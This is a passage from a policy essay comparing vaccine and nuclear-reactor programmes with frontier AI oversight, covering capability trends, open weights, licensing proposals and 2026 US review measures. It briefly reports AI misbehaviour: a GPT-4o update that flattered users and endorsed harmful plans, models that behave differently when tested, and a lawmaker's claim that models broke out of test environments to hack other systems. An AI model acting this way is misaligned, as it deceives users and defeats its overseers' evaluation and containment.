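$$\frac{0.7\times\$1\text{ billion}}{0.3}\approx\$2.3\text{ billion}.$$

That is more than Moderna's entire first American order. For a country losing thousands of people a week, a few months were worth far more, so the state was willing to take a gamble that would have been foolish for a small company.

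Pfizer complicates this account because it took no American money to develop its vaccine. That vaccine, made with the German company BioNTech, was the first the FDA authorised, a week before Moderna's. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if the FDA allowed their use. Moderna needed cash earlier, but Pfizer was rich enough to build its factories at its own risk once it had a buyer. So a promise to buy may be enough for a large company, and it costs the state nothing if the product fails.

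Money was only one reason for the speed. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which part of the virus to target. The trials also ended after a set number of volunteers had fallen ill, so widespread infection shortened them. Pfizer's final analysis needed at least 164 cases, and 170 appeared in less than four months. With fewer infections, the same trial could have taken far longer, whatever the government spent.

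### The evidence that the programme shortened

Although the phases overlapped, the Moderna and Pfizer trials were far larger than most phase 3 trials. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and Pfizer about 44,000, and half of the participants in each trial received a placebo. Of the 170 Covid-19 cases in Pfizer's trial, 162 were in the placebo group.

The programme mainly shortened the follow-up. The FDA asked for a median of two months of observation after the last dose for emergency authorisation, and at least six months for full approval. It chose two months partly because most serious reactions to earlier vaccines had appeared within six weeks.

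| Question | Evidence when the FDA authorised the first vaccines |
|---|---|
| Does the vaccine prevent illness? | Large placebo-controlled trials |
| What are the common side effects? | Tens of thousands of people, mostly followed for about two months |
| How long does protection last? | Only a few months of data |
| Is it safe for children and pregnant women? | Very little data |
| Does it cause harms rarer than about 1 in 5,000? | Too rare for the trials to rule out |

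The last line would have looked much the same after a slower programme. By the 3/n rule, a trial in which none of 15,000 vaccinated volunteers develops an illness can rule out only rates above about 1 in 5,000. Heart inflammation later turned up in about one in 10,000 boys aged 16 and 17 after their second Pfizer dose. In April 2021 regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after finding six cases of a dangerous clotting disorder among nearly seven million people. Monitoring after release found both problems, which a longer trial of the same size would probably have missed.

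Once a working vaccine had been authorised early, it was hard to justify leaving trial volunteers on a placebo, so the companies offered them the vaccine. The trials then lost their comparison group, and monitoring couldn't easily replace the evidence it would have provided on protection and side effects after a year or two.

Political pressure threatened the evidence more than the fast schedule did. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election of 3 November 2020. In October the FDA published its two-month rule over White House objections, which made that date practically impossible. Nine vaccine makers had already promised publicly not to apply without phase 3 evidence. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they would take a vaccine fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September, then rose to 60 percent in late November, after the trial results came out.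 The results probably caused most of that rise, but they would have reassured a worried public less if the FDA had dropped its conditions to suit the president.

### Spreading the bets

Warp Speed supported six main vaccine candidates. Two used messenger RNA, two used a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into cells, and two contained proteins made in a factory. These methods are called platforms, and candidates on the same platform can fail for the same reason.

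An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If each of six candidates has a 0.3 chance of success and they have nothing in common, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-0.7^6\approx0.88.$$

Now suppose that a platform works with probability 0.5, and that a candidate on a working platform succeeds with probability 0.6. Each candidate still has a 0.3 chance overall. With two candidates on each of three platforms, the chance of at least one success is

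$$1-\left(0.5+0.5\times0.4^2\right)^3\approx0.80.$$

With all six on one platform it is

$$0.5\times\left(1-0.4^6\right)\approx0.50.$$

| Bets (illustrative) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Six unrelated candidates | 88% |
| Two on each of three platforms | 80% |
| One on each of three platforms | 66% |
| Six on one platform | 50% |

Three vaccine candidates on three platforms give a better chance of success than six on one, at half the price. Adding more candidates to a single platform can't raise the chance of success above 50 percent.

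The FDA eventually authorised four of the six candidates, though it did not authorise Novavax's until July 2022. In May 2020 nobody knew which candidates would work, and no messenger RNA vaccine had ever reached the market, so a probability of 0.3 seems pessimistic only in hindsight.

The Energy Department backed several reactor designs too. X-energy's design uses helium gas as a coolant and Kairos Power's uses molten fluoride salt, so a problem with TerraPower's sodium coolant wouldn't affect either. But all three designs need the same scarce uranium. The American Nuclear Society's *NASA and Radiant selected to receive HALEU* lists Kairos and X-energy's fuel subsidiary beside TerraPower among the companies promised fuel in April 2025.

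In the same invented example, HALEU arrives on time with probability 0.5, and each design then succeeds with probability 0.6. Three designs that depend on this fuel have a 47 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 66 percent if their outcomes were independent. Adding a fourth design would raise the 47 percent only to 49, while adding a second, independent fuel source with the same odds instead would raise it to 70. The awards to two enrichment companies in January 2026 may therefore protect the programme better than another reactor design would, provided the two companies don't fail for the same reason.

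### Three designs or one?

A vaccine programme needs one good product that factories can then copy by the million, whereas a reactor programme needs its fifth and tenth plants to be cheap. The strongest evidence on construction costs supports having the same firm build the same model repeatedly.

This is the argument for standardising on one design, and Westinghouse's AP1000 is the obvious candidate. Builders have finished two at Vogtle, the NRC has approved the design, and it uses ordinary fuel. In October 2025 the government announced a partnership with Westinghouse's owners to build at least $80 billion worth of the company's reactors. A country that funded only AP1000s would avoid the HALEU problem and could keep the same crews moving from site to site.

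Vogtle's cost is a good reason for doubt, because if it stems more from the design itself than from building it for the first time, repetition would lock in an expensive plant. A single design also can't suit everyone. X-energy plans four 80-megawatt reactors for a Dow chemical plant in Texas, and one AP1000 produces more than three times as much electricity as all four combined.

Licensing gives some support to both sides. The NRC reviewed two closely related Kairos test reactors, and the second review used 60 percent fewer staff resources, which is what standardisation should achieve. But experience may also carry over between designs. Stein expects later applicants to benefit from what the NRC learned on the first three. In June, X-energy expected its construction permit by the first quarter of 2027, but the NRC issued it on 9 November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit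 Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR*).

The demonstration programme pays up to half the cost of building the first plant of each of several designs, so it funds several designs at construction, the most expensive stage. That is defensible if some of them can do things the AP1000 can't, but the department will have to choose among them before it pays for any second plants.

### Which tools help each other

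The tests in *Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation* help to separate the conflicts. Warp Speed did well on consistency, which is whether tools reinforce each other in pursuit of one goal. Pfizer earned nothing from its contract unless the FDA authorised the vaccine, which gave it a reason to run a convincing trial. A smaller example from Kemmerer is the environmental study that the NRC and the Energy Department produced together. The NRC used it for its permit, and the Energy Department can use it when deciding whether to release money. The grant for the reactor and the support for its fuel were much less consistent, because the government treated the grant as urgent and left the fuel for later.

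Kemmerer's goals also lacked coherence, meaning they could not all be met together. The Energy Department wanted the plant running within seven years. After the invasion of Ukraine, the company and Congress both wanted to avoid Russian uranium, but there was no other commercial supplier, so the plant could not meet both goals. Warp Speed's goals of speed and public confidence were compatible, but aiming for a vaccine in time for an election conflicted with public confidence.

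A policy mix is congruent when its goals and tools all push in the same direction. The reactor programme is meant to lead to fleets of reactors but pays only for first plants, so it depends on customers such as Meta to order the rest. Warp Speed concentrated on making vaccines and neglected administering them. By mid-December 2020, Washington had given the states about $340 million for that work, compared with more than $10 billion for development and purchases. About three million Americans had received a first dose by the end of the year, against a target of 20 million.

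| Pair of tools | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract and independent approval | Reinforce | The company gets paid only if the regulator accepts the evidence |
| Public money and overlapping trials | Reinforce | Companies stop waiting to protect their own cash, and the trials stay the same size |
| Early talks and formal review | Reinforce | The regulator learns the design before the clock starts |
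| Reactor grants and fuel policy | Conflict if the fuel comes later | The finished plant can't run |
| Two-step licence and capped grant | Conflict | Investors pay for late changes to the design |
| Several designs and learning by repetition | Conflict during construction | Each design gets fewer copies |
| Legal immunity and meagre compensation | Conflict | People take a risk for the public and get little help if it harms them |

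Legal immunity and independent approval are harder to classify. Vaccine makers had good reason to ask for immunity. In 1976 insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine, which delayed the vaccination programme until Congress took on the liability. But legal immunity, like the older vaccine injury fund, makes patients rely more on the regulator.

In 2020 the US government agreed to pay Emergent BioSolutions $628 million, largely to reserve space at its Baltimore factory for making Covid-19 vaccines. In March 2021 the companies discovered that ingredients of another vaccine had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, spoiling up to 15 million doses. The FDA hadn't yet cleared the factory to supply Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, so no American had received a dose of it made there. House investigators later put the total destroyed over the life of the contract at nearly 400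 million doses.

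## How frontier AI differs from reactors, drugs and aircraft

Emergent needed the FDA's clearance before vaccine from its factory could reach Americans. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no such checkpoint before release. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic spends months training a model on many thousands of specialised chips. Training produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers that computers use to answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks. The company can then offer the model to hundreds of millions of people in a day.

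### Eight successors in one review

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. If the NRC's 18-month deadline for deciding on a new reactor had applied to GPT-5 from that date, the decision would have been due in February 2027. By late November 2026, OpenAI had released eight successors, about one every two months: GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 (for coding), 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6 and 6.2. Anthropic moves at a similar speed. Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out, according to the commentator Zvi in *AI #195*.

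Version numbers make frontier AI development look faster than it is, because a new release may be the same underlying model with more tuning, and companies rarely disclose when it is. A nuclear regulator would treat such a release as a change to an approved design. Tracking what the models can do would be a better measure of the pace.

The best-known one comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has each AI model try every task six times. It then fits a curve, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes and which has roughly this form:

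$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon, $h$, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as $h$. The horizon uses human time to measure how hard tasks are, and the AI itself usually finishes them several times faster.

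Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months.

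Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into a Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6, released 13 months later, scored 167. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that five points have corresponded to about one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon, so 14 points a year also implies a doubling roughly every four months.

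| Measure | Recent rate | Change during an 18-month review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's numbered releases | One about every two months | About nine releases |
| METR's horizon, trend since 2019 | Doubles every seven months | 6 times longer |
| METR's horizon, faster trend | Doubles every four months | 23 times longer |
| Epoch's index | 14 points a year | 21 points, more than the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 |

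### How far to trust the curves

The latest time horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving METR with few that could show its upper limit. Cotra adds that the human completion times for many of the longest tasks are guesses. METR now warns that its original set of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

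Equal steps on the chart can also represent unequal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

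A more basic complaint is that the tasks are unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR itself acknowledged. A computer can mark every answer, no other people are involved, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Naam compares the curve with records of real research tasks inside two AI companies. At 80 percent success, models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards. Projections from METR's data were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap arises because METR's testers were new to each task, and someone who already knew the code might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for that would still leave the projections three or four times too long.

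METR has started to address this. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new round of results from longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that in one task models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

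These objections should make a government slow to believe that AI will soon replace most researchers, but they are less reassuring about misuse. An employer needs an AI that nearly always succeeds, while someone trying to break into a computer can fail and try again. If each attempt has a one in five chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89 percent. Real attempts are only partly independent. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed at another third, so retrying would have helped only with the rest.

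The pace may also be rising because developers use AI to build AI, whereas the NRC has never had to plan for reactors that help design their successors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a METR team examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question.

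### Fast models and slow buildings

Other parts of the AI industry move at a speed that a nuclear engineer would recognise.

| Step | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Four to five years | TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024 |
| Power connection for a large data centre | Up to seven years | The wait that Dominion Energy gave in 2024 for the largest sites in northern Virginia |
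| Data centre | Usually one to three years | xAI got its first in Memphis running in about four months in 2024, inside an existing factory |
| Training a new frontier model | Months | |
| Further tuning | Weeks to months | |
| Release | A day | |

The slow steps give older policy tools something to work on. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city needs land, building permits, a grid connection and a huge delivery of chips, and its owner can't easily hide it. (Meta's order for Natrium reactors even ties its plans to the NRC's timetable.)

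Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that if training the best models takes enormous and visible computing power, governments need to watch only five to ten companies. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrower than the one for nuclear material. Each type of equipment that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 makers worldwide, but many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Governments could therefore let a company buy such chips only if it follows their safety rules.

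Officials can also count computing power in advance. A company knows roughly how many calculations it will run before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training, and sometimes not until after release. Several governments have therefore used a total of $10^{26}$ calculations as a sign that a model needs closer attention.

Belfield acknowledges that his argument fails if more computing power stops producing better models, or if developers find much more efficient methods or learn to spread training over many small sites. Evidence of greater efficiency came soon afterwards. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why an international report on AI safety needed an update before its first year was over. The best score on an exam set by experts in over 100 fields had risen from about 5 percent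 to 25 percent in 2025, and they found that such gains had come largely without bigger training runs.

Belfield expected each leading company to do one or two frontier training runs a year. OpenAI's six releases a year suggest that much now changes between those runs, and METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. So inspectors who watched only the data centres would know how many chips a company had but could miss much of the progress it made with them. A reactor licence covers one reactor, whereas a data centre needs planning permission once, and its owner can then train one model after another in it.

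### Copies

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, would be a one-terabyte file. It would fit on a drive the size of a bank card, and a 10-gigabit connection could send it across the world in under 15 minutes. Running the copy takes an expensive server, but far less hardware than training the model did.

| Technology | Time to make another one | What an authority can do after a problem |
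|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Years | Shut the plant and seal the site |
| Airliner | Months | Ground the fleet |
| Medicine | Days or weeks per batch | Stop sales and recall stock |
| AI model on the company's own computers | Minutes | Order the company to switch it off |
| AI model with published weights | Minutes | Punish the publisher, but not recover the copies |

By Collingridge's test, a model that stays on its developer's computers is easy to correct, even easier than a drug, because the company can withdraw it everywhere at once. The company loses that ability once it publishes the weights or someone steals them. Several developers publish their weights, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese maker of Kimi, and OpenAI has published the weights of a smaller model. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to undo its safety training, usually at little cost.

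Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models matched the best closed models on its index after about three months, on average. Its 2024 estimate, which used a different method, was about a year. Scores may overstate open models' ability if developers tune them to do well on tests, but even a year is shorter than an 18-month review. If one country spent that long examining a closed model while developers elsewhere were free to publish, an open model of similar ability could be available before the decision. The licensing requirement would still have given people some time to fix security holes or prepare for misuse. By contrast, if the NRC refuses to license a reactor, that reactor can't run while the refusal stands.

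### A product that keeps changing

One AI model helps students with essays, advises patients, writes banking software and looks for security flaws, and its maker can't list all its uses in advance. This makes it hard to write a safety case, which covers only a stated use. A reactor, by contrast, makes heat. Doctors may prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, but the molecule stays the same, and the maker needs approval before making any important change to the drug or how it is made.

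Developers also change frontier models after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had begun to flatter them and endorse foolish or harmful plans. The company withdrew the update within days. No aircraft maker could have altered a whole fleet, or reversed the change, that quickly.

A model can do more when someone adds tools, such as a web browser or a program that lets it run its own code, even if its weights stay the same. METR has to choose and adjust this software for each model before testing it. Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, describe a big gap between models and the products that companies build from them. Examining the model alone therefore doesn't show what people will do with it, much as a certificate for a jet engine doesn't cover every aircraft that might carry it.

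Newer versions aren't always better behaved. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted, a fault he thought developers had already fixed. This is one reviewer's impression from the first days after release, but if he is right, a good record for one version is weak evidence of how the next will behave.

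### A short record and no target

Aviation and nuclear regulators can calculate accident rates because they have decades of records of both accidents and flying or operating time. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, has more than a thousand entries, mostly from news reports. These entries can't be turned into an incident rate, because nobody knows how often AI is used or how many incidents never reached the news.

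Heavy use reveals a model's common faults quickly, as it did with GPT-4o, but two months without a disaster would show little about the risk of rare ones, even if the whole world used the model. Radiant's 60-day reactor test will show just as little, but Radiant can keep running the same design for years. An AI model may be replaced after two months by a successor so different that the evidence doesn't carry over.

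For reactors, engineers handle this problem with probabilistic risk assessment, which relies on the known failure rates of parts. An AI model has no such parts, and developers can't yet trace most of its behaviour to particular weights. Testing a model directly is slow when the reliability to be shown is high. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The gap between 99 percent and one failure in a billion hours gives some idea of how far AI testing is from aviation's, though a failed software task isn't an accident. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

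Frontier AI also has no agreed safety target to test against. No government has yet set a number, such as the highest acceptable yearly chance that a model helps to kill 1,000 people. American nuclear regulators took three decades to set their safety goals.

### What scholars make of the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four groups: the early years of atomic research, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works on safety regulation are fairly new and the most optimistic. These works recommend that AI developers set acceptable levels of risk in advance, as reactor operators do, and decide beforehand which events they must report. They also recommend an outside regulator with technical expertise.

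The groups borrow from different parts of nuclear history. Reactor rules deal with companies that want to operate legally but could have an accident, while arms control deals with governments and others who may cheat. Frontier AI raises both problems because people can copy model weights, and safety inspections do little about a stolen model. Drawing on work by Sastry and colleagues, Hatz also describes limits to the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors find them harder to detect, and nuclear technology has no equivalent of a file that spreads the finished capability.

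Hatz mainly concludes that an analogy can be useful even where it fails. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead. AI proposals that lock in one country's advantage may be rejected for the same reason. This is a fair defence, but Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so the 43 works leave out scholars who found the comparison useless and didn't pursue it.

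Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity instead. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Berkman Klein Center (2025) excerpts, rejects both utopian and catastrophic forecasts that treat AI almost as a separate species. They divide progress into invention, product development and diffusion (adoption by people and organisations), each with its own speed. A laboratory may invent a better method in months, but a hospital has to test it, retrain its staff and sort out who is liable. Governments may therefore have much more time than METR's curve suggests. The essay's outline, which Stephens quotes in *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends using that time to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient enough to absorb harm that isn't prevented.

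Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is a normal technology doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that they were puzzled when interest in their essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed people, since their case was never about one model. They also describe their view as almost a tautology, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against it. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

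Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform whole economies within a couple of years, but it is a weaker reason to relax about the worst harms. This is because a single criminal with a capable model doesn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt it, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research before customers adopt it.

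## Licensing and pre-release review of frontier AI

A government that wants to examine an AI model before release has only weeks to do it, but supporters of licensing still want to borrow the approach from slower-moving industries. In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus told Congress that AI needed something like the FDA, and others have since proposed licences for training large models, releasing them or running the biggest data centres.

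### Would an FDA for AI work?

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) is the fullest scholarly test of the idea. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. He and Ezell call the FDA's method "approval regulation," in which the regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company can go ahead. A government can also require tests without having the power to block a product. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, made developers report certain test results but didn't make release depend on them.

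Combining the tests with a veto makes a company test more than it otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to convince than the company's own managers. The company also tries to stay on good terms with the regulator, since much of its future profit depends on products that still need approval. AI developers would probably feel this pressure even more than drug companies do, because they replace their models every few months.

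Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets the conditions that make pre-release review work for medicines. Researchers can pool results from thousands of patients because the patients all took the same drug. An AI regulator would have to decide when retraining or new tools had turned a model into a new product, and whether evidence about the old version still applied.

An unapproved drug also does little harm in storage, but an unapproved model can do harm before release because thieves can copy its weights and run them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some approvals should come before a large training run. Events have since strengthened their point. In November 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,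 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A review that begins when a model is ready for release comes too late to prevent such incidents during testing.

Drug regulators mostly know what can go wrong. They can look for liver damage, measure how often it happens and estimate how serious it will be. With AI, people can list some possible harms but can't estimate how likely they are, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. There are also harms that nobody has thought of. Testers often look for dangers by red teaming, or acting as attackers, but they can only try attacks that somebody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem with the stress tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

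A bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it, but an AI model could help someone release a pathogen or a computer virus that crosses borders. Strict AI rules in one country therefore protect its people less than strict drug rules would. Some developers could also move to a country with weaker rules.

Even the FDA has trouble making companies do the studies they promise. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008. Bank supervision depends on more than 60,000 examiners across several US agencies, and no comparable workforce oversees AI.

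Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for frontier AI. A 1906 US law only let the federal government inspect medicines already on the market and remove bad ones. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and it didn't require companies to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, by which time researchers had learned how to run good trials. Governments could likewise start with registration and incident reports for AI, then add a veto once testers know what to measure. It helps that frontier training runs use enough computing power for officials to detect most of them.

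Carpenter and Ezell admit that a weakness of this plan is that disaster may come before anyone has learned the lessons. Congress passed the 1930s law after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 Americans. Waiting for a pandemic before learning the same kind of lesson would be reckless.

### What Washington did in 2026

In 2026 the US government did things in the opposite order. It began blocking models before it had a published standard for judging them.

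On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's statement that it doesn't authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

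On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and another advanced model. Export controls normally restrict what companies sell or share abroad. Anthropic had already put Fable 5 on sale, with tight limits on what users could do with it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that customers got the models back the next day, after 19 days.

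Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of American companies. This restricted preview lasted two weeks. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) says roughly 100 organisations had approved access and complains that the government never published how it chose them.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary licensing system. His main complaint was that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence, including the officials in charge. Until they had a standard, he expected them to answer every request for a public release with a no. (The essay carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent OpenAI's views, though OpenAI would benefit from the clearer rules Ball wants.)

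Ball also thought the delays were expensive. A developer earns back much of its training costs in the few months before rivals catch up, and investors are building data centres on the assumption that developers can sell worldwide. At OpenAI's recent pace, a 30-day review would take up half the time between numbered models unless it ran alongside the company's own final tests. Ball added that developers can't improve their safeguards without seeing how ordinary people use a model, and that limiting the best AI to a few powerful organisations is dangerous in itself.

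Ball was too pessimistic about the government's answers. Fable 5 came back within three weeks, GPT-5.6 got its wider release, and OpenAI later put GPT-6 Astra through the review, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "productive". But he was right about the missing rules. The White House finished the framework by the start of August and kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part.

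A secret standard also wastes the main advantage of approval regulation, which is that it gets companies to do more testing. A drug company runs extra trials because it knows the FDA will ask for them. If an AI developer doesn't know what the government wants to see, the threat of a ban gives it more reason to lobby officials than to run a particular test.

There is a good case for the government's caution. Ball himself calls the risks serious and blames earlier officials for dismissing them. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs banks or hospitals, a few weeks' warning lets defenders fix some of them before attackers can use the model too. Semafor's *View* also defends the secrecy, arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so there isn't much of a standard to reveal. In this account, the review is mostly a way for the government to learn what upcoming models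 can do, including abilities it may want for its own cyber operations.

This is a better reason to hide the tests than to hide everything else. De Mooy points out that the government has long published the technical limits that determine which products export rules cover, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI, so that a developer would know before the end of training whether its model needed a review, without learning the test questions.

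De Mooy also wants a fixed time limit on the review, after which the company could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave reasons. This would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. The FDA's 30-day limit for blocking a first drug trial works the same way, but such a trial puts only a few dozen volunteers at risk, and the FDA doesn't let a company start selling a drug because the agency missed a deadline. A safer rule for AI would allow a limited release, which De Mooy lists among the possible outcomes, if the review was unfinished at the deadline, and would set a date for the next decision.

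### Who could stop a model?

Several of the plans that followed would let a company release a model without a licence, but would give the government the power to stop the release.

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier and give it access to their records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which has a similar reporting rule but puts more limits on the government.

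Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has favoured an agency like the one that regulates aviation. In an essay of 30 November, he asked Congress for independent testing of models before release and for government power to block any it considers unsafe. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to train its successors.

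In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a new regulator, outlined in 16 notes, that could make rules, demand reports, fine companies and issue emergency orders. He hasn't decided whether it should license models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would sort models into hazard levels, as the government already does with nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make the biggest developers submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

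| Plan | Who decides | On what test | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Officials, in a group led by the National Security Agency | Classified cyber tests | Up to 30 days, with no public rule for what happens next |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department runs the tests | Computing power determines who must take part | Before release |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary | Imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days |
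| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Model stays available unless the judge suspends it |
| Amodei's November outline | Government, after independent tests | Mandatory safety thresholds | Tests before release, then a possible 60 to 90 days before the model helps build others |
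| Sunstein's commission | Preferably five commissioners | Imminent or catastrophic threats, for emergency orders | Report on risks within 90 days of its creation |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Government sets hazard levels and independent examiners check safeguards | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control | Hazard levels ready within six months |

The FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders would fix much of what went wrong in June. The Commerce Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it. The first order would last at most 45 days, and a final one at most 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model because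 of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government couldn't use export controls for that purpose.

The bill gives the verifiers a much vaguer standard. They would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings society $20 billion of benefits a year, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion (both figures are invented). The model passes as long as the yearly probability of a disaster satisfies

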